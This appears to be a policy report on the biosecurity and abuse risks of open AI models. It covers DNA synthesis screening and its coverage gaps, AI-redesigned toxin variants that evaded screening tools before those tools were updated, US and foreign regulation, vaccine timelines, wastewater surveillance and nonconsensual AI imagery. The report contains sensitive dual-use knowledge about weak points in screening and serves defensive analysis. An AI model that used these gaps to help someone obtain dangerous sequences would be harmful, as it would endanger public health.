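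Automation could eventually remove much of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, an AI-directed robot with two arms that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In *LabApprentice* (2026), the model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while researchers did the bench work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells.

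With robotic laboratory systems, the person requesting an experiment needs less skill, but the people maintaining the robots still need plenty, which for now limits who can use the systems. An open model released today will still be available if such equipment becomes cheap and reliable, so anyone who relies on the skill barrier when judging the model's risk has to consider later tools as well as those available on release day.

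### People who already have training

Some groups may be more worrying than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with a university background in biology could gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the answers. Specialists in the relevant field mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can combine AI's advice with their members' skills and equipment. Insiders may be able to bypass checks that would stop a stranger. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs.

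A small relative increase in trained people's chance of success can add more risk than a large one in novices' chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a trained person's chance by half, from 1% to 1.5%. If 100 novices and five trained people make an attempt, AI adds 0.009 expected successes among the novices and 0.025 among the trained people. This example shows why the Active Site result isn't enough to determine the overall risk.

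There is less evidence about trained people. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. This suggests AI could help even specialists, but the test does not measure what they would achieve in a laboratory. The METR essay recommends starting pilot studies of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define for new research.

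There are far fewer trained people than novices, and many of them work where colleagues or safety officers might notice something suspicious. But lack of skill is not much of an obstacle for them, so protection against them depends more on workplace oversight and controls on materials.

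## How well does screening of synthetic DNA work?

Synthesis screening is the main check on access to the materials a biological attacker would need. Screening means that companies that make DNA or RNA to order examine what was ordered and who ordered it. Good screening software reliably recognizes known dangerous sequences, and by late 2025 its developers had largely fixed a weakness in detecting sequences redesigned by AI. Coverage is the bigger problem, because many suppliers show no public sign of screening, the new US rules apply only to buyers with federal funding, and some laboratories can now print DNA on their own machines.

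### From order to delivery

A biologist orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier a sequence of letters, and the supplier makes the matching molecule. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each one with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the material. When the software flags a sequence, a specialist works out what it is and may question the customer before the supplier ships or refuses the order. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers should also report suspicious orders to the authorities where appropriate, and governments are responsible for investigating who is behind them.

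Suppliers need specialists because many flags are false alarms. Dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless relatives. A 2004 US law, for example, made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without permission, and covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) points out that this definition arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine.

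Dangerous orders are also so rare that even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its software flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless orders. Specialists would have to review about 1,010 orders, 99% of them harmless. A less sensitive setting that flagged only 0.1% of harmless orders would reduce the number to about 110, but it might also miss some of the ten dangerous ones.

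In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the specialists with an automatic comparison against a preselected list. This method was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and the companies withdrew it within months after criticism. Later that year, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers.

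Customer checks matter most when the software does not recognize a sequence. A supplier that does not know what the sequence does may still notice that a new customer has no laboratory, or that an order does not fit the customer's stated work. The account and payment checks that stop fraud likewise do not depend on content.

This works only if the supplier also checks customers whose orders are not flagged. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the first stage of a 2024 US framework, which required suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy when a sequence was flagged. If the software missed a dangerous sequence, the rule would not have required a customer check. Checking every customer closes this gap, though it does less to stop a trained insider at a legitimate institution.

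### AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software looks for similarity to known sequences. AI protein-design software can make similarity a less reliable sign of danger, because it can propose variants of a known protein that have a different sequence but may still fold into a similar shape and do the same job.

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker used AI to rewrite the sequence of a known toxin and sent the results to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

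Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) followed this pilot with a much larger study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source design software to generate variants of proteins of concern, then tested whether the suppliers' screening tools would flag them. The team worked on computers and did not make the proteins. The tools could not reliably detect the variants. According to Microsoft's summary of the study, thousands went undetected, though this is a count rather than a detection rate.

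The team then worked with the companies to update the software. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reported for the trade publication GlobalSpec. The study mainly measured improvement by how well the tools detected variants that seemed more likely to keep the original protein's function, so the 97% should not be read as the detection rate for every variant that AI can produce.

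The remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, because a protein that looks functional on a computer may not work in reality. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work and also differ enough to escape the updated software. Someone whose order escaped would still have to pass the customer check and do the laboratory work. But the misses also show that the updated software still uses the same basic method, inferring danger from resemblance.

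The 2026 paper reports a harder test of the four updated tools. Two performed well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. On one demanding part of the test, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale that penalizes both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A supplier's protection therefore depends partly on which tool it uses. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell screening tools or synthetic DNA, so independent testing would make the results more convincing.

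Wittmann and colleagues warn that existing screening software would become ineffective if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. In July 2026, they judged that current design models largely could not do this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will restrict access to credible pandemic agents for many years but gradually become less effective as protein design advances.

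One possible successor is software that predicts what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest case, then moving to the more complex functions of pathogens. No version was ready for everyday use by July 2026. Even this approach might struggle with some unfamiliar sequences. Wittmann and colleagues expect suppliers to need information about the customer and related orders in those cases.

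Because the study's design software was open source, the fix had to be made at the suppliers. Developers who want to help suppliers could watermark their models' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. But users of an open model could disable the watermark, as users of Stable Diffusion did.

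### Repair before disclosure

Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw the pilot's results at a workshop in 2023 and advised the team that it probably should not distribute the paper. The full study appeared on October 2, 2025, after the updates were in use. The team still restricts some of its data, and researchers must request the sensitive material behind the 2026 paper from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva.

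The embargo on the PHP flaws in October 2026 ended early, within days of suppliers learning about them. Secrecy was easier to maintain for DNA screening because far fewer people had to act. A DNA supplier's software update applies to every order it then receives, and its customers, unlike website operators, do not have to install anything.

Even so, keeping the weakness secret for two years was risky. Anyone with the same open-source tools could have found it in the meantime, and suppliers were exposed until they updated. The case is good evidence that people can strengthen screening once they know about a problem, but weaker evidence that they can do so quickly. The repair also did nothing for suppliers that do not screen.

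### Audits of suppliers

Tests of screening software show what a supplier could catch. Auditors who place real orders test the whole process, including the customer check and the specialist's judgment.

In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and the address of a London house. Scientists had helped choose the piece so that it would pose as little hazard as possible. The newspaper found that many companies screened their orders only some of the time or not at all. Epstein and colleagues think the industry probably took the story as a warning about its reputation.

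Compliance still looked poor in a more recent audit by Epstein and colleagues, who report that 36 of 38 companies supplied the test orders. The IGSC disputed the auditors' interpretation. Supplying an order isn't necessarily a failure, because a company may properly ship a sensitive sequence to a customer it has good reason to trust. But a failure rate anywhere near 36 in 38 would matter far more than the 3% of AI-redesigned sequences that the updated software missed.

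*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets set by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which suggest how much remains to be done. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It aims to prevent would-be attackers from learning which providers are weak, which limits how much detail auditors can safely publish.

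### The US rules after May 2025

US screening policy began as voluntary guidance in 2010. The 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding that researchers buy only from suppliers that screened. The requirements were due to take effect in two stages, in April 2025 and October 2026. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

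The replacement arrived 15 months after that deadline. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main duties. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

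- send orders above a minimum length through a screening service that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Under the 2024 framework, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will now set standards, verify the screening services, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A researcher who violates the policy can immediately lose funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

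*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it must do in a short time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a future administration could revise the policy.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

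### S. 3741

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would close most of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on January 29, 2026. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells the equipment for making it, including resellers. It would apply whether or not the buyer had federal funding.

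The Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen orders against a government list of sequences of concern and verify their customers' identities. They would also need a way to share information about suspicious orders while protecting customers' privacy. Auditors would check compliance, partly through simulated attacks at random intervals, and a supplier that kept failing could lose its approved status. The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and organizations for up to $750,000.

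The bill is also meant to limit the burden on ordinary research. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years, which matters because AI may make screening less effective.

In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have commercial reasons to support such a law. It would put the duty to screen on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, and stop careless suppliers from undercutting those that already pay to screen.

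Despite this support, neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by mid-November 2026. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

### Suppliers and laws abroad

Screening rules outside the United States are also incomplete:

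| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who must screen | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy (NSTM-6) | Issued, full effect in October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Loss of funding, with a ban of up to five years, for the funded buyer |
| US bill S. 3741 | Introduced, not enacted | All suppliers that sell to US customers | $750,000 |
| UK screening guidance | Published in October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary | None |
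| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual global revenue |

The British government has said it would consider making screening mandatory, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group. Under the EU proposal, member states would audit suppliers, focusing on the riskiest. A bill in New Zealand would also require private suppliers to screen, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

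China and India have no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they follow its standards. Export laws in more than 50 countries restrict shipments of certain genetic material, so suppliers there need to know what they are sending abroad. But in most places regulators can punish a supplier only after proving that it shipped something dangerous to a foreign buyer without a license.

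Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The share of DNA that is screened is probably higher than the share of suppliers known to screen, because some suppliers may screen without announcing it and the count gives a tiny supplier the same weight as a market leader. But an attacker needs only one willing supplier, so the unscreened share matters even if it is small.

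American rules may influence foreign suppliers, because US customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that requirements for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. NSTM-6 will have a smaller effect because it covers only federally funded buyers. A foreign supplier could also screen only its American orders.

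### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA inside a laboratory, so its owner does not need to send sequences to a supplier. The usual checks then take place only if the manufacturer builds them into the machine.

Earlier US guidance only recommended that manufacturers of DNA synthesis machines identify sequences of concern before a machine prints them and verify the machine's buyers, according to *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a health department page from ASPR. NSTM-6 makes identifying these sequences a technical requirement. Machines bought by federally funded laboratories must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* shows that screening can be free and automatic, work on benchtop machines and keep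 the customer's sequence private.

Screening on a benchtop DNA synthesizer relies mainly on the sequence, whereas a specialist at a DNA supplier can also call the customer about an odd request. The manufacturer can verify the laboratory that buys the machine, but other people may use it later. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, quoted in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), therefore treats checks on equipment buyers as one of several layers of control.

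Older DNA synthesizers are the hardest to control. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, noted that NSTM-6 applies only to newly made synthesizers, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. A rule that took full effect in 2027 could therefore leave machines without screening in use for as long as they work.

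## Why is human biology harder to defend than software?

If a dangerous DNA order gets past the supplier and someone releases a pathogen, protection depends on public health agencies, medicine and people's own immune systems. New medical defenses take far longer than software updates. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the first vaccination outside a trial came 332 days after the virus's genome was published, and a year later many countries had still vaccinated few people. Respirators, cleaner air and wastewater monitoring can work against pathogens nobody has seen before, and governments can put them in place in advance. But few places have them at scale, and the evidence that they prevent infections is uneven.

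### A patch and a vaccine compared

A vaccine goes through roughly the same stages as a software fix, but most of them take longer and cost more.

| Stage | Software fix | Vaccine against a new virus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the weakness | Anyone with the code can search it before an attack | Doctors usually have to notice an outbreak before laboratories can read the virus's genome |
| Designing a remedy | A programmer changes the code | Scientists choose a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognize |
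| Testing | Automated tests take minutes or hours | Volunteers take the vaccine, and researchers wait to see who falls ill |
| Making | Another copy costs almost nothing | Factories produce and check every batch |
| Delivery | Most devices download it | Health workers give each person a dose, often after refrigerated transport |
| Acceptance | Automatic updates need no decision from most users | Each person decides, and some refuse |

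Testing a vaccine is slow partly because researchers have to wait for infections, which faster computers can't speed up. Suppose 1% of unvaccinated people fall ill every three months, and a trial needs 100 cases among them to measure how well the vaccine works. The trial would take three months with 10,000 unvaccinated volunteers and 15 months with 2,000.

Regulators also hold vaccines to a higher standard than users hold software updates, because nobody can remove a vaccine from the body. A side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 would probably not appear in a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people, but it would harm about 10,000 if a billion people took the vaccine.

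Even a good vaccine leaves some people exposed. People who take drugs that suppress the immune system may respond to it weakly, and some infants are too young to receive it. Their safety depends on the people around them not infecting them. They are harder to protect than an old hospital scanner that cannot take updates, because a hospital can disconnect the scanner from its network but cannot cut a person off from all human contact.

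### The Covid-19 timeline

Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease. The dates show where the time went:

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | The full genome becomes public | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 2 |
| March 16, 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| July 27, 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin their large trials | 198 |
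| December 2, 2020 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| December 8, 2020 | First vaccination outside a trial | 332 |
| December 31, 2021 | More than 90 countries remain below 40% coverage | 720 |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, so an AI model that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. For a less familiar pathogen, design could be the slowest stage, as it has been for HIV, and AI might help much more.

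For much of the world, delivering COVID-19 vaccines took longer than developing them. The World Health Organization wanted every country to reach 40% coverage by the end of 2021, nearly 13 months after the British authorization. Over 40 countries did not reach even 20%, according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024).

COVID-19 vaccines still prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported deaths in 185 countries and territories (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

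### What a vaccine in 100 days would have changed

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed cutting the time needed to develop a new vaccine to 100 days. The G7 and G20 governments backed the idea, now called the 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments.

Barnsley and colleagues estimated what the mission would have achieved against Covid-19. They fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, leaving out China. They then started vaccination 232 days earlier in each one, so that the first doses anywhere came on April 20, 2020. They estimated that 8.33 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if restrictions such as school closures had been the same as in the real pandemic.

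Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.8 million of those lives and low-income countries for only 260,000, partly because the model kept each country's rollout as slow as it actually was. With enough manufacturing to prevent shortages and health systems able to reach 40% of people in the first year, the total rose to 11.01 million, about 2.7 million more than a faster vaccine alone would have saved.

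Governments might have used an earlier vaccine to reopen sooner. In that scenario, the model projects 5.76 million fewer deaths and a total of 12,600 fewer days of restrictions across countries, an average of about 70 days per country.

These estimates are probably optimistic about timing. The mission aims to have a vaccine authorized and ready for large-scale production by day 100, but in the model people receive doses that day. The mission's 100 days also start when authorities declare a threat. The WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, so day 100 would have been May 9.

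Testing is the hardest stage to compress. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on day 65, so a 100-day schedule would have left 35 days for all human trials. A trial that waits for infections usually cannot finish in that time, so regulators would have to rely more on volunteers' immune responses and on experience with similar vaccines. Much of the work would have to happen before the outbreak, such as testing vaccines against related viruses and keeping factories ready to switch products.

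### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

Much of that preparatory work has stalled. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the target as "not yet achievable in many areas". Over the previous year, only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks moved to a later stage of trials, one each for Ebola, Rift Valley fever and mpox. Treatments were further behind than vaccines, with few candidates in mid-stage trials.

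Research funding for Covid-19 fell by 18% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29%. The US government was among the top three funders for every disease, so its later cuts hurt the whole effort. In August 2025, it ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines, with a listed value of $500 million. Developers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus quickly, so these were among the projects most relevant to a 100-day response.

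Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, although they were still negotiating how to share pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. African countries also expanded their capacity to make and regulate vaccines. But the secretariat that tracks the mission is due to close in March 2027, and as of January 2026 it had not settled who would take over its work.

### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

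The 100 days cannot start until someone notices the outbreak. Infected people shed viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor, so a laboratory can monitor a whole city through its wastewater. Most programs use PCR, a cheap and sensitive test that detects only the pathogens it was designed for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal a new or engineered virus.

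*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal money supported wastewater and other monitoring at about 1,500 sites in the United States, covering roughly 45% of the population. Few programs look for unexpected pathogens. Funding averaged about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025, fell to $155 million in 2026, and would fall to $70 million under the president's request for 2027.

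Metagenomic sequencing costs more because human viruses make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined data from earlier wastewater studies with infection rates to estimate the yearly cost of detecting a virus at a single site. For a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, the estimates depended heavily on which study's methods and sewers they assumed:

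| Share of people infected by the time of detection | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | over $1 billion |

In a city of a million, a system that detects an outbreak once 1% of people are infected would need 10,000 infections, while one that detects it at 0.01% would need only 100. If infections double every three days, the more sensitive system would detect the outbreak about 20 days earlier. At the lowest estimate, running it would cost about $40 million a year at 20 sites and nearly $3 billion at all 1,500. A few well-chosen sites therefore look affordable even at 2026 funding levels, if laboratories can match the best results from earlier studies.

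Laboratories can cut the cost by first enriching the sample for a chosen list of viruses. This lowered the yearly cost of detection at 0.01% to between $69,100 and $287,000. But Grimm and colleagues warn that enrichment may make the system less sensitive to viruses that are not on the list, which are the ones metagenomic sequencing is supposed to find.

One network already sequences wastewater this way, and by October 2025 it was processing samples from twenty US cities, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. SecureBio Detection (2026), which helps run the network, reports that it detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. Nobody knows how many cases it missed, and measles is easier to recognize than a virus with no close relatives in the databases. The network's fastest warning came seven days after sampling, and SecureBio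 Detection thinks it could cut that to three with enough money. AI models now handle the suspicious sequences that are easy to judge, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Adalja and colleagues found that some programs have no connection to the local health officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and that some airport results do not routinely reach the nearest city.

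### Respirators, filters and ultraviolet light

Defenses that clean the air block or damage airborne particles whatever pathogen is in them, so an attacker cannot evade them by redesigning a protein. They resemble the account and payment checks that stop fraud without reading the message. But cleaning the air does little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

US standards require N95 respirators to trap at least 95% of airborne test particles. To work well, they must fit tightly and stay on, which may be why trials comparing them with surgical masks have given much less clear results than laboratory tests. In 2020, many hospitals ran short of disposable respirators. Reusable ones would ease shortages because each can last for months. At an assumed price of $30 each, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. A government would have to buy them in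 advance, because every country would want them at the start of a pandemic.

**Air filters.** A filter removes particles from a room's air, much as ventilation does by replacing the air. If ventilation changes the air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more changes, the amount of virus in the air settles at about a third of its previous level. Infections will usually fall by less, because people also infect each other at close range and in other rooms. A portable filter for one room typically costs a few hundred dollars. Many buildings' ventilation systems can take better filters, though stronger fans and regular filter replacement add to the cost. However, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, acknowledge that a review of air-treatment devices found no clear evidence that they reduced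 respiratory infections.

**Ultraviolet light.** Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers point them at the upper part of a room. In a randomized trial in Australian care homes, there were 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in each six-week period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, according to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025). The trial's conclusion was that the lamps did not reduce infections. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, interpret the result more favorably, based on a significant reduction in the cumulative number of infections. That reduction was found in a secondary analysis chosen after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

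Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that appears safe for people within exposure limits, so they can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. In laboratory tests, they inactivated airborne bacteria at a rate equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes an hour, far more than ordinary ventilation provides.

There is little evidence yet that far-UVC lamps prevent disease. Kristensen and colleagues compared ten Danish care homes without the lamps, one with lamps in common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but just 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, a difference that could easily be chance. If the lamps had caused the whole reduction, adding more should have worked at least as well. The trial was not randomized, it counted urinary infections as well as respiratory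 ones, and the paper lists the lamps' manufacturer among its affiliations. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a stronger test, a randomized trial that compares far-UVC with identical-looking placebo lamps and counts infections over three years.

The Danish team put five lamps in a 78-square-meter common room. If each lamp costs $1,000, the lamps for that one room cost $5,000 before installation and replacement, so care homes and hospitals are more realistic places to start than every office and school.

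### Can biology be patched?

Engineers can rewrite or replace a flawed program, but doctors cannot redesign the human body to remove a weakness, which is why people sometimes say that biology cannot be patched. When the PHP flaws became public, websites went offline until they could install the fix. Closing schools and workplaces during an outbreak also limits exposure, but it is far more disruptive, and it cannot stop all contact because families still need food and have to care for their sick.

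Pathogens that spread from person to person also keep multiplying while defenders work. If 100 people carried a new virus and infections doubled every five days, there would be about 100 million infections after 100 days. If respirators, cleaner air and fewer gatherings slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be about 100,000. General defenses can therefore be very valuable even if they never stop an outbreak, because they reduce the number of people infected before a vaccine arrives. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but administrators can disconnect infected machines, erase them and restore them from a backup.

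A virus can also change while people are waiting to be vaccinated. Several countries had vaccinated few people when the more dangerous delta variant of Covid-19 arrived in 2021. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that biology currently favors attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

But some remedies can reach people who are already vulnerable, so the slogan is wrong if it means that none can. An 80-year-old can benefit from a vaccine designed last year, and vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people by making others less likely to infect them. Meanwhile, a ten-year-old camera may never receive another update, and much of the software in hospitals and factories goes unpatched for years, so a comparison that considers only browsers and phones overstates how easy software is to defend.

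Defenders can also prepare much of their response before an outbreak. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models stockpiling a vaccine that works against a whole family of SARS-like viruses. Countries would begin using it once reported deaths worldwide passed a set level, while developers were still making a vaccine for the specific virus causing the outbreak. The plan depends on finding a vaccine broad enough to work against a virus nobody has seen. Better ventilation and more hospital staff do not require such a scientific advance, and they are useful every winter.

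Defenders can develop a vaccine against a new pathogen, but usually too late to protect the first people infected. Better AI shortens stages such as vaccine design and sequence analysis much more than it shortens trials or delivery. If someone uses an open model to help produce a pathogen, defenders are unlikely to have a new vaccine within weeks, so the harm in the first weeks depends mainly on what they prepared beforehand.

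### Mirror life

The immune system helps all these defenses, and it can often fight a pathogen it has not encountered before. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that this help might fail against mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Many of the molecules of life can take left- or right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same set. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite set. The scientists argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize such bacteria properly, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not stop them either.

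Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. The group, which included some who had worked toward the technology, recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The danger remains uncertain because researchers have inferred it from experiments on individual molecules, and building the organism would be the most direct test.

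Respirators might still protect people, because they trap particles by size and movement, whichever way the molecules face, and certain drugs might treat individual patients. But nobody could put respirators on wild animals or filter the air over farmland. If the bacteria became established in soil and water, people might have no way to remove them. In the formula for expected harm, the share of attempts that gets past defenses would be close to 100%, and safety would depend almost entirely on nobody making the organism.

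## What if the harm is done as soon as the model produces its output?

Some AI outputs can harm people before anyone sends or uses them. A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, arguably wrongs that person as soon as it exists. Someone with an open image model can make one on a home computer, where it never passes through a filter or platform. Defenders then have to discourage people from making such images, or help the victims afterward. Both are worthwhile, but neither does much to stop a determined person who already has the model.

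### Harm at generation

Harm at generation is complete once the model has produced its output. Defenders have several chances to stop a scam email, because it does no damage until it reaches a victim and leads to a payment. They have no such chances when the harm occurs at generation, so the share of attempts that gets past defenses in the formula for expected harm is 100%. Defenders can then only reduce the number of attempts or the damage that follows.

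The main examples are child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for the nonconsensual images. AI-generated child sexual abuse material includes altered pictures of real children and images of children who do not exist.

### Does creation itself wrong the person depicted?

On one view, making the image wrongs the person depicted even if they never find out, because it uses their likeness for a sexual purpose they never agreed to. Hiding a camera in a changing room likewise wrongs people who never discover it. On another view, most of the harm comes later, when other people see the image, someone uses it to make threats, or the person depicted learns of it.

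The philosopher Carl Öhman described a difficulty for the first view in *Introducing the pervert's dilemma* (2020). Most people accept private sexual fantasies about others. A fake sexual image that its maker never shows to anyone seems similar, yet most people think it is wrong. Öhman responds by looking at the whole practice of making such images, which mainly targets women and reinforces their unequal position, rather than at a single private image.

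Private creation also carries a practical risk, because a partner can find the file, a hacker can steal it, or its maker can publish it years later after a quarrel. Even someone who thinks the harm comes from distribution therefore has a reason to object to private creation, because of that risk.

Whether making an image counts as a harm in itself affects what counts as a defense. Suppose 1,000 people each make one such image, 100 of them try to share it, and platforms block 80. An open model is then released, and 3,000 people make an image and 300 try to share it, but platforms have improved and block 280. In both cases, 20 images spread. Better moderation has canceled the marginal harm if only distribution matters, but if making the image is itself a wrong, the release has added 2,000 wrongs that moderation could not prevent.

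Threats fall between these views. An extortionist can send the image to no one but the person it depicts, so it may never appear on a public page where a moderator could remove it. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, reports to a British helpline for children had already passed the 2025 total, and 95% involved boys. These reports include real images as well as fakes.

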